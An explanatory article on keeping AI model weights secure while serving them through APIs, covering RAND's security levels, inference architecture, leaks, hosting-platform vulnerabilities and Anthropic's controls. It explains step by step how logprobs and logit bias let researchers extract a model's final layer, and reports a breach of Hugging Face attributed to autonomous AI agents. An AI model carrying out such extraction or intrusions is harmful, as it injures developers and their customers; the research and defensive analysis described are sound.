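# Keeping AI model weights locked away while giving access through APIs and fine-tuning interfaces

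## What does it mean to separate holding a model from using it?

A trained large language model is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. To run the model, a computer needs these weights and the architecture, which specifies how to combine them in calculations. The companies behind the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep the weights to themselves, on secured machines that belong to them or to a cloud provider. Customers use the model by sending text to those machines over the internet, and never receive the weights.

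Keeping the weights locked away protects an expensive asset. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research institute RAND on which much later work builds, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent of computing per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the study's first author, explained that monitoring on the company's servers no longer matters once the model runs elsewhere, and that a little further training removes the model's trained refusals.

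### What happens when a model answers

A request arrives as text, and software cuts it into tokens; three English words make about four. The inference server, the machine that has the weights in its memory, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, multiplying by weights at each. At the end stands a single list $h$, from which the server will work out the next token. The length of $h$ is the model's hidden dimension. A last matrix of weights, $W$, then projects $h$ onto a longer list $z$, as the survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes. This longer list has one score, called a logit, for each of the $V$ tokens in the model's vocabulary:

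$$z = Wh, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

The right-hand formula turns the scores into probabilities. The server draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token until it draws one that marks the end of the answer.

Customers' programs send their requests through an API (application programming interface). The provider decides whether the API returns only the tokens or also some of their probabilities, usually as logarithms called "logprobs". Either way, the customer's computer never needs $W$ or any other weight, because the server does all the multiplication.

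Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves by training the model further on a smaller set of examples, which makes the desired answers more likely. A variant that takes less compute freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. The server then uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than $W$. Providers can also offer fine-tuning remotely. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains on its own machines, and the customer gets back a name for calling the altered model but never receives the weights.

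Model weights are easier to lock away than other parts of an AI system. They are too big to memorise, and RAND observes that most uses of them do not require the freedom to read the whole file. An engineer can memorise an architecture, however, and many researchers have to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from the public web. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the know-how behind a model and finds it much harder to contain, because a valuable idea can leak in a short conversation, so a company may lose that know-how even if its weights are perfectly secure.

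### Publishing the file, sharing it, or serving it

A developer can give others access to a model by publishing its weights, sharing them with a chosen partner, or serving the model through an interface.

Developers often publish their models' weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Anyone can download such a model, run it in private, study it and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it.

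Giving a partner a copy of the model puts the file on machines the developer does not run, among people it did not hire, even if a contract limits what the partner may do. In 2023, by Nevo's account, Meta gave its first Llama model to almost anyone who asked, and somebody posted it online. In early 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral uploaded a Mistral model known as Miqu to a public website. Nevo does not count either as a serious security failure, because neither company had treated the file as a secret worth much effort to protect, and Meta planned to publish its model anyway. That is fair, but both cases also show that a file can leak through whichever holder is least careful with it.

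If a developer releases a model file with a program that checks for a valid permission before running the model, anyone who has the file can find the check and delete it. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), who consider this design in *OML*, propose instead building the check so deeply into the computation that removing it would ruin the model. They expect the full version to take years of research. Their working version relies on hidden fingerprints and financial penalties, which can punish unauthorised use but do not physically prevent it.

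Serving a model through an interface avoids the problem because the developer never releases the file. Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, made the early theoretical case for this approach in *Structured Access* (2022), which starts from the observation that a model is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which they can use. Earlier debate had focused on which information a developer should publish and which it should hold back. Shevlane thought this a poor way to control a technology with good and bad uses, and gave the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, and those who did had full use of the model. No intermediate level of disclosure would have allowed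 only the good uses.

An interface offers a middle option between publishing a model's weights and giving no access. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, limit their number, treat classes of customer differently and change the rules later. When Shevlane wrote, OpenAI sorted uses of its GPT-3 model into those it generally allowed, those it banned and those it judged case by case. If a capability turns out to be dangerous, the developer can withdraw it, which is impossible once other people have copies of the weights. Shevlane also expected interfaces to provide some of the advantages of open models. Customers would fine-tune a model through the interface, with the developer vetting the changes. Outside researchers would submit tools for examining the model's internals, and the developer would run them and return the results.

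Serving a model without releasing its weights makes users dependent on its owner. Cheng and colleagues point out that the owner can filter what users send, modify what comes back or swap the underlying model without asking. Users cannot verify which model answered or be sure what happens to the data they submit, which is a real obstacle for a hospital or a bank. Shevlane considered the broader complaint that structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers. He answered that open release lets people use a technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and that free availability often helps those who already have power. An employee, for example, cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. He proposed that governments or independent bodies set the rules of access. His argument weakens the idea that open release is democratic by nature, but the hospital still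 has to trust the provider, and his remedy works only where such bodies exist and have authority over the company.

### Exfiltration, extraction and distillation

An outsider can try to get what the developer is withholding in three different ways, and a defense against one may be useless against the others.

Exfiltration means copying the weight file out of the developer's machines. Nevo sketches a typical route: an attacker sends an employee a message that runs hidden code on the employee's computer, moves from there to the company's servers, finds the weights and sends them out. The two leaks he knew of in 2024, Llama and Miqu, were milder because both began with copies the developer had given to others. The defenses are ordinary security measures, such as encrypting storage, guarding buildings and letting fewer people read the file.

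None of that would have hindered the attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which used only ordinary API access. It worked backwards from a model's answers to the weights that produced them, which is extraction. For under $20, it recovered the whole final matrix, the $W$ of the formula above, from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to changes of coordinates that don't affect the output. This also revealed the models' hidden dimensions, 1,024 and 2,048. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers found the exact hidden dimension and estimated that recovering the full matrix would cost under $2,000. Although one layer is a small part of a model, the attack obtained real weights through the API. It would have lost the measurements it depended on if the API had returned only text and given users no control over the scores.

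Someone with access only to a model's text answers can still distill it by training another model on those answers until it acquires similar abilities. This doesn't require the original model's weights. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made the same kind of accusation against six companies, including these three.

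According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries to Copy* (2026), Anthropic traced each campaign to a laboratory using the internet addresses and request metadata in its logs. Stopping the campaigns was harder because a new account replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Shevlane had suggested query quotas to curb this sort of copying, and RAND's measures include a limit on queries from the same credentials. But 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Even perfect detection of suspicious requests would not stop a thief who copies the weights from storage, because the thief sends no requests.

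### RAND's five security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker a system at each level should withstand. The table lists the levels with the rough resources of a single attack operation, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues restate them.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Scale of one operation |
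|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but existing access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as intercepted communications |
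| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL4 and SL5 differ more in how badly attackers want the file than in who the attackers are. The leading states can mount SL4-type operations more than a hundred times a year but reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most. The specialists RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought nothing would seriously delay a top state operation. The higher levels are therefore best read as informed judgement, with little public evidence to test them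 against.

A security level is also only as strong as its weakest defense. RAND lists 38 routes to the weights, including extraction and distillation, and stresses that extra spending on defending against one does not make up for a gap in another. For example, encrypting the main copy of the weights does not protect them if an attacker can steal a forgotten second copy from a poorly guarded server.

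In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) holds that developers can now build to SL5 with proven technology, at least for data centers that only run finished models. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls and allows six to twelve months to put them in place. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, according to a Financial Times report cited in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

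### A very large file that must stay readable

The size of a leading model's weights helps the defender. They fill at least a terabyte, or eight trillion bits, while Nevo estimates that a typical chatbot answer contains some thousands of bits. At 8,000 bits each, a billion answers carry as much data as one terabyte of weights, so a thief copying the file has to move far more data than any single user's conversations contain. The difference is much smaller for a service as a whole. With the 100 million daily users that Nevo credited to ChatGPT in 2024, a billion answers is ten days' traffic if each user gets one answer a day.

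A developer can encrypt a model's weights in storage and in transit between machines, but the processor ordinarily needs the unencrypted numbers to run the model, which helps an attacker. Cryptographers have schemes for computing on encrypted data, but the most demanding security plan for AI developers does not rely on them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit group that works with the leading laboratories, has the AI chip decrypt the data internally. It also calls for tamper protection around the cores and memory that hold the unencrypted data during computation. A model in commercial service has to answer at any hour, so its developer cannot keep the only copy encrypted in storage, and a readable copy of the weights stays inside a machine that takes outside requests for as long as customers can use the model.

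## How is a service built so that requests reach the model but people cannot reach the weights?

A hosted model runs as a chain of programs, and only one of them needs the weights. A developer can therefore let millions of people send requests to the first program while keeping almost everyone, including most of its own staff, away from the one that has the weights in memory.

### The path of a request

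A request first reaches the gateway, a server that accepts connections from the internet and has no copy of the model. The gateway checks the request's secret key, finds the account it belongs to, and rejects the request if the account has used up its allowance. An intruder who took over the gateway could read customers' text and send requests in their names, but would find no weights there.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the filters the company built for its Claude Opus 4 model. The filters are separate language models with their own weights. They read the incoming text and the outgoing answer and block a narrow class of harmful content, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic can lift some of these blocks for organisations that have a legitimate need and that it has vetted. RAND also suggests that, from SL2 upwards, the developer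 put a prefix known only to itself before the customer's text, so that the model never receives exactly what the customer wrote.

The request then arrives at the inference server. One widely used serving program is Triton, from the chip maker Nvidia. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, explains how it works. Triton looks up which model the request is for and passes it to a "backend", a component that can run models of that type. In the backend for models written in Python, one process receives the request, while another loads the model and runs it. The two exchange data quickly through memory that both can access. The server must hold the customer's text and the readable weights at once, and it is the only point on the request's path where an intruder could take both.

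The answer travels back through the output filter and the gateway to the customer, and the developer keeps a log. Anthropic runs slower and more accurate monitors over past conversations, which can reveal a new trick for getting past the filters but can't stop an answer that has already gone out. Although the log contains private conversations and no weights, it matters to the security of the weights because investigators need it to reconstruct a break-in. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to protect the monitoring logs.

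These checks work only on the routes where the developer has installed them. Anthropic collects ratings of its models' answers through separate human feedback platforms, and from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological weapons filters did not run on that traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The lapse concerned misuse of the model, not theft, but a company could overlook a side route to the weights in the same way. RAND's SL3 measures therefore rule out any way of using the model that bypasses monitoring.

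### The path of the weights

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping them on secured servers, never on local devices such as laptops. An administrator of the storage system can then copy the file but cannot read it without a decryption key. From SL2 upwards, RAND calls for keeping all such keys in a dedicated key management system.

Encryption therefore shifts the problem from who can copy the file to who can obtain the key. A few employees usually can, and so can the serving software, because servers restart at all hours and operators don't want to wait for someone to type in a password. Anyone who takes over one of those employees' accounts or the software's credentials can get the key and read the weights.

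Once it has the key, the server decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the multiplication. The serving program can then read the weights, and so can anyone with full administrator rights on the machine and any malicious code that gains those rights. If the developer rents the machine, the cloud company's staff may also be able to read them, unless confidential computing prevents it.

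One such machine would be fairly easy to monitor, but a popular service needs many, and the developer also uses the weights for other work. RAND considers five situations in which a developer has to protect them: training, research on the finished model, the company's own use, the public API, and installations where another organisation runs the model itself. Each may need its own copy, and backups and additional data centres add more. Every copy has its own administrators and its own settings, which can be misconfigured. In one mistake that RAND cites, AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023, as much space as dozens of copies of a one-terabyte model would take up.

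Copies of the weights held by cloud partners are the hardest for a developer to supervise. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to match its own controls, including code review by more than one person, audit logs, penetration tests, protection against insiders and approval for model deployments. Audits can show whether a partner meets these requirements, but the partner's own staff run the machines day to day.

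### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND drew up its list of attack routes by searching the literature and interviewing 32 experts, including security staff at the leading AI companies and government specialists. Where it found no real attack of a given type, it included the route only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several said they knew of secret cases.

| Group | Routes | Examples |
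|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using flaws in software that the company has not updated, or flaws its maker does not yet know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password; finding one published by mistake |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws or deliberate back doors in the login or encryption system |
| Bypassing the main defenses | 3 | Wrong settings; a second, less protected copy |
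| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; prompts that make a server run code; extraction; distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; reading the signals a machine gives off; reaching computers that are not on any network |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampered equipment or code; a vendor that has access to the data |
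| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting an agent hired |

A real theft usually combines several of these routes. The breach of the password manager LastPass, one of RAND's examples, started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. Some routes are very cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker remote control of a device.

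RAND's experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely over physical, supply-chain and human attacks, which researchers seldom study in public. Most agreed that nobody could yet say how feasible AI-specific attacks were. RAND expects that its assessment, if anything, understates the threat, because only a fraction of attacks become public.

### What RAND would do first

The first of RAND's priority measures is to gather all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. Most other controls depend on this one, because a company cannot log access to a copy it has forgotten.

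RAND also recommends that fewer people have permission to access the weights, since an attacker can get into any authorised account through theft, bribery or threats. Some of the experts insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens, while others called a cut that deep unnecessary or unworkable.

Hardened interfaces greatly ease that dispute. Most work with a model does not require reading the whole weight file, so a program can run, test or train the model for employees without giving them the weights. RAND recommends that this program offer only simple operations and contain as little outside code as possible, all of it well established. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and the individual bug is "just a detail". RAND reasons that a persistent attacker will eventually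 find a mistake in any large body of code.

An insider programme is needed because some people keep their access to the weights. A spy might, for instance, pose as a fellow campaigner and tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a leak would slow it down. Measures against disloyal staff also work against outsiders who have stolen a loyal employee's password, because the two look the same on the network.

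RAND recommends paying outsiders to attack these defenses. For SL3, it calls for an elite external team with a substantial budget and access to the system's design and code. The team also simulates an attack by a malicious employee. At SL4, the company also regularly tries to extract its own weights, using both automated and manual attacks. RAND's last recommendation is confidential computing, because the other measures leave the weights readable in the server's memory. Nearly all the experts wanted it, though in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for commercial use.

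Since any single barrier may fail, RAND also asks for independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The experts agreed more on which measures belong at each level than on which contribute most to security, so a company that can afford only some of them has little guidance on which to choose.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 controls

Anthropic has published one of the more detailed accounts of such measures in use. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections from its safety policy, and reported more than 100 new security controls. By then, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles.

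An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person has to approve the request at that moment. The permission expires automatically after a limited time. Stealing one person's account is therefore not enough to reach the weights, and the security team has less to monitor because fewer people have access at any moment. The second person's approval adds less protection if they give it out of habit without reading the reason.

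An intruder might try to reach the weights by adding a few lines to the code that handles them. Anthropic requires engineers to sign every change to that code cryptographically, which ties the change to a particular engineer's key. Some changes also need additional reviewers, and named teams are responsible for the most critical parts of the code. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that these checks don't slow engineers down.

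Anthropic employees' computers run only approved programs, so a malicious attachment should fail to start even if somebody opens it. Anthropic reports that this restriction, together with monitoring software, blocks less sophisticated malware, and it calls such controls a key part of its security strategy. It also plants honeypots, which are decoys that honest employees have no reason to touch. Anthropic says it borrowed most of these controls from other security-conscious organisations, but it considers its limit on outgoing data unusual. That limit was still preliminary in May 2025.

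The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, untargeted state campaigns, and employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes state programmes that single out Anthropic, and employees who have such access or can request it. RAND's SL3 is stricter about employees, since it also covers those with existing access. Two-person approval makes theft harder for an employee with access, but in 2025 Anthropic did not promise to be secure against such an employee. It also said it still had to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

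Anthropic (2023) has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times, reaching version 3.0 in February 2026. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new text as keeping the ASL-3 measures in place across Anthropic's models and requiring security to cover insider threats as well. For the industry as a whole, the text recommends protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. The risk reports Anthropic began publishing that winter include an appendix on weight security. The August 2026 edition changed that appendix, and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the change to AI models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks.

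### Why the serving software is the weak joint

Two-person approval and locked-down laptops control how people get to the weights, but the serving software accesses them thousands of times a second without approval, while processing text that strangers wrote. This software also tends to be the kind of program RAND warns against. Triton, for example, can run models from every major AI framework, which takes a great deal of code, and a mistake in any of it may give an attacker access to the machine.

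Some hosting companies also let customers upload models. Several common model file formats can contain code that runs when a server opens the file, so a company that hosts a customer's model may be running untrusted code alongside other customers' models.

Wiz tested this in 2024 at Hugging Face, a site for sharing and running AI models. Its researchers uploaded a model containing hidden code, broke out of the compartment meant to confine it, and gained enough access that they could have reached other customers' private models. A separate weakness let them read and overwrite other customers' stored applications. The two companies worked together on the repairs, and Hugging Face added continuous scanning for such weaknesses.

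Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the same approach at Replicate, a smaller hosting company, took the researchers from their own model to a queue that carried many customers' requests and answers. They could have read and altered other people's traffic and queried private models. That would have given an attacker free use of the models and a start on extraction or distillation, though not a copy of them. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. Within 24 hours, according to a summary of Replicate's own account (nickstenning, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*), the company had encrypted its internal traffic and removed network privileges that customers' models did not need. The Hacker News (2024) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw against customers.

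Ordinary customers of OpenAI or Anthropic send text and cannot upload a model, so they cannot attack this way. The flaws that Wiz found in Triton in 2025 are more relevant to a company that serves only its own model. Without an account or an uploaded file, an attacker could send requests to the server and exploit a chain of three flaws, beginning with an error message that revealed too much, to take full control of the machine and steal the models on it. Nvidia acknowledged the report within a day and released a fix 81 days later, on August 4, 2025. That month, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) announced another Triton flaw, from the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Exploiting it also required no login, and Nvidia has fixed it too.

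A gateway that forwards only checked text in a fixed format should keep most such requests from reaching the inference server. It does not protect against an intruder who is already on the internal network and can contact the server directly.

Large cloud platforms have had similar trouble. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has twice found ways to take models from Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running them. *ModeLeak* showed that if a company deployed a poisoned model from a public collection, that model could copy out the company's other models and fine-tuning adapters. *Pickle in the Middle* later showed that an outsider could swap a customer's model for a malicious one while the customer was uploading it with the service's toolkit, and then run code on Google's serving machines. In their own test environment, the researchers used this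 access to read the files of other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including a complete model with its trained weights. They reported the flaw on March 5, 2026, and Google finished fixing it on April 15. The researchers had used a language model to search the code, which greatly sped up what would have been days of analysis, and attackers can do the same.

Researchers found all of these flaws and reported them privately, but criminals look for such flaws too. RAND cites ShadowRay, which the security company Oligo described in March 2024 as the first known campaign of attacks on AI workloads.

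In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the entire break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were involved. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, including some for cloud systems, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Losing service credentials is serious for a company with secret weights, because they may be all that the key management system requires.

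Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site, and later found no bulk extraction from databases on the machines it examined. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the logs that investigators reviewed does not prove that no data was taken.

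## Which parts of commercial models have leaked through their APIs?

Researchers with ordinary accounts have extracted information about closed models by sending requests the API allowed and doing arithmetic on the replies. They have recovered one layer of weights from two small OpenAI models, the hidden dimensions of three others, a design detail of another model, and reasoning text that three companies had meant to hide. Unlike Wiz and Unit 42, they did not have to run their own code on a hosting company's machines.

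### How the scores give away the last layer

The leak comes from the model's last step, $z = Wh$, which turns the hidden vector $h$, of dimension $d$, into $V$ logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. $W$ has $V$ rows and $d$ columns, and $V$ is usually much larger than $d$. Meta's first LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192, while GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

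Carlini and colleagues exploited this difference in size. The model computes each list of $V$ logits from only $d$ numbers, so the lists can vary in only $d$ independent ways. Anyone who sees enough complete lists can count those ways and learn $d$.

Take a toy model with five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Suppose three prompts lead to the hidden vectors $(1,2)$, $(2,1)$ and $(0,3)$. The model multiplies each of them by $W$, and the three lists of logits form the columns of a matrix $Q$:

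$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\2&1&3\\3&3&3\\0&3&-3\\1&-1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

An outsider sees only $Q$. Its third column is twice the first minus the second, so the third prompt added no information about the layer. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns. Here the rank is two, which is the hidden dimension. In general, $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors, so the rank of $Q$ can't exceed the hidden dimension $d$, however many prompts the outsider sends.

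Computers round their numbers, so in practice no column is an exact combination of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions in which the columns spread out and measures the spread in each as a singular value. For the toy matrix, the singular values are about 6.9, 5.2 and 0. Rounding would turn the zero into a tiny positive number, but the values would still drop sharply after the second. For five of six open models, whose dimensions are public, the method's result was within one of the correct number. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions at its normal precision.

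The same data also gives the layer itself, in altered coordinates. In the toy case, the outsider can simply keep the first two columns of $Q$:

$$\tilde W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\\3&3\\0&3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=W\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The entries differ from those of $W$, but the relations between tokens are the same. In both matrices, the third row is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. For a real model, the decomposition $Q = U\Sigma X^{\top}$ gives $U\Sigma = WG$, where $G$ is an invertible $d \times d$ matrix that the attacker doesn't know.

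More queries cannot determine $G$. Because $Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$, a model with $WG$ as its last layer and earlier layers that produce $G^{-1}h$ would give exactly the same answers. Carlini and colleagues proved that some such ambiguity always remains in the usual transformer designs. The normalisation steps in these models narrow the ambiguity to a rotation or reflection, which leaves about $d^2/2$ unknown numbers instead of $d^2$, but the researchers had an efficient algorithm only for the attack that leaves all of $G$ unknown.

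They also saw a possible way to resolve the ambiguity. Companies often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, so it can take only a few values, and probably only one choice of $G$ would make every entry an allowed value. Finding that choice is a hard problem in general, though not necessarily for every model.

### Two options that worked together

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned complete lists of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, which seems far too little when the vocabulary has 100,000. Those few numbers were very informative, however. A token's logprob is its logit minus a correction,

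$$\log p_i = z_i - \log\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j},$$

and the correction is the same for every token in the list. The difference between two logprobs is therefore exactly the difference between two logits. Differences are all the method needs, since adding one constant to every score leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Customers could find the scores outside the top five by using another option, the logit bias, which let them add a chosen amount to the logits of up to 300 tokens. This option could be used to ban a word, for instance, or to limit the model to a fixed set of replies. A large enough bias also moved a token into the visible top five, and the customer could then subtract the bias to get the token's original score. By repeating this for other tokens, a customer could assemble the complete lists of scores that the algebra requires.

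Carlini and colleagues showed that the attack still works without logprobs, at roughly ten times the cost, by tracking which token ranks first as the logit bias changes. It also works if the API reveals only the top token's logprob and restricts the bias to two values. All their attacks needed some form of logit bias, so removing that option would block them.

### What the attack recovered

The researchers tried the method on five OpenAI models available on January 1, 2024. They chose these five because OpenAI had given permission in advance.

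| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The team extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. Once corrected for the unknown $G$, the recovered weights had root-mean-square errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 (the paper's introduction gives a looser figure, a mean squared error of $10^{-4}$). For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix was off by about 0.02 on the open models used for testing. The team could also tell from the scores which of two common normalisation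 methods ada and babbage use, which the API was not supposed to reveal.

The attack was harder to carry out unnoticed than these prices suggest, because it needed so many queries. Extracting ada's layer took up to 20 million queries and babbage's up to 40 million, and the estimate for the GPT-3.5 models is up to 400 million each. A provider could look for such traffic, although Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often evaded earlier systems for detecting malicious queries.

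The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 7B it has 131 million weights (32,000 tokens times 4,096 dimensions), about 2% of the total, and in LLaMA 65B the share is 0.4%. The share is larger in very small models, and is more than a third in the open model Pythia-70M. Someone who steals only this layer can't generate a word, because all the layers that turn a prompt into $h$ are missing. The team saw no obvious way to extend the method to the layer before, since its simple algebra doesn't work on the nonlinear calculations there.

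The hidden dimension may have been the more interesting secret because it tends to grow with the total number of weights, which OpenAI had refused to disclose for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Competitors could have used the hidden dimension to guess roughly how large a model OpenAI was running for a given price.

### An independent estimate, and a case for leaving the leak open

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 complete lists from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and calculated that estimating its hidden dimension would cost under $1,000. OpenAI's API returned slightly different results when the same question was repeated, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware, so they had to work out which lists belonged together.

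Their singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but they reported a hidden dimension of about 4,096. They reasoned that designers traditionally choose powers of two, and that some 500 faulty lists would have raised the count from 4,096 to 4,600. This argument is plausible but rather weak, because OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a dimension of 1,536 and two of the LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656, none of which is a power of two. The measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650. Outsiders couldn't check the estimate against the number OpenAI had confirmed to Carlini's team, because OpenAI had the exact figure withheld.

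The researchers then guessed from the width of 4,096 that gpt-3.5-turbo used around 7 billion weights for each token, because most known models of that width did. Its total number of weights could be much higher if it was a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its weights at a time.

Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability, while Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call it a feature that providers might want to keep, because it can identify a model. All the score lists a model can produce form a flat $d$-dimensional space inside the $V$-dimensional one, just as the toy model's lists all lie on one plane, and two different models almost never share the same space. In tests on Pythia, whose makers published many snapshots from its training, Finlayson's team could tell one snapshot from those just before and after it.

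A customer could use this to work out what a provider had changed without announcing it. If the scores change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the space shifts in only a few directions, a LoRA adapter is likely, though the team left an efficient test for that to future work. A completely new space suggests full fine-tuning. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to someone else's open model in breach of its licence, unless the company had first fine-tuned the model slightly to disguise it.

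Finlayson and colleagues judged that these benefits outweighed the harm, because knowing a model's width does not let a competitor recover its weights or improve its own product. That seems right about the weights but less convincing about the model's outputs. Once somebody has mapped the output space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, each further complete list of token probabilities takes about 800 requests instead of 25,000, and anyone can publish the map for others to use. Complete lists are better than plain text for training an imitation. The researchers acknowledged this effect but considered it minor, since imitation was already a known threat.

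### Fitting an ellipse

A year and a half later, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, asked what it would cost to learn more about the last layer. They used a step that the simple algebra leaves out. Nearly all language models normalise the hidden vector just before the last layer, which means rescaling it to a fixed length. If the toy model did this, all its hidden vectors would lie on a circle, and $W$ would stretch the circle into an ellipse on the plane. For a real model, the hidden vectors lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions and the scores on a $d$-dimensional ellipse. The ellipse's shape shows how $W$ stretches space, which determines about half of the unknown numbers in $G$ and leaves only the rotation unknown.

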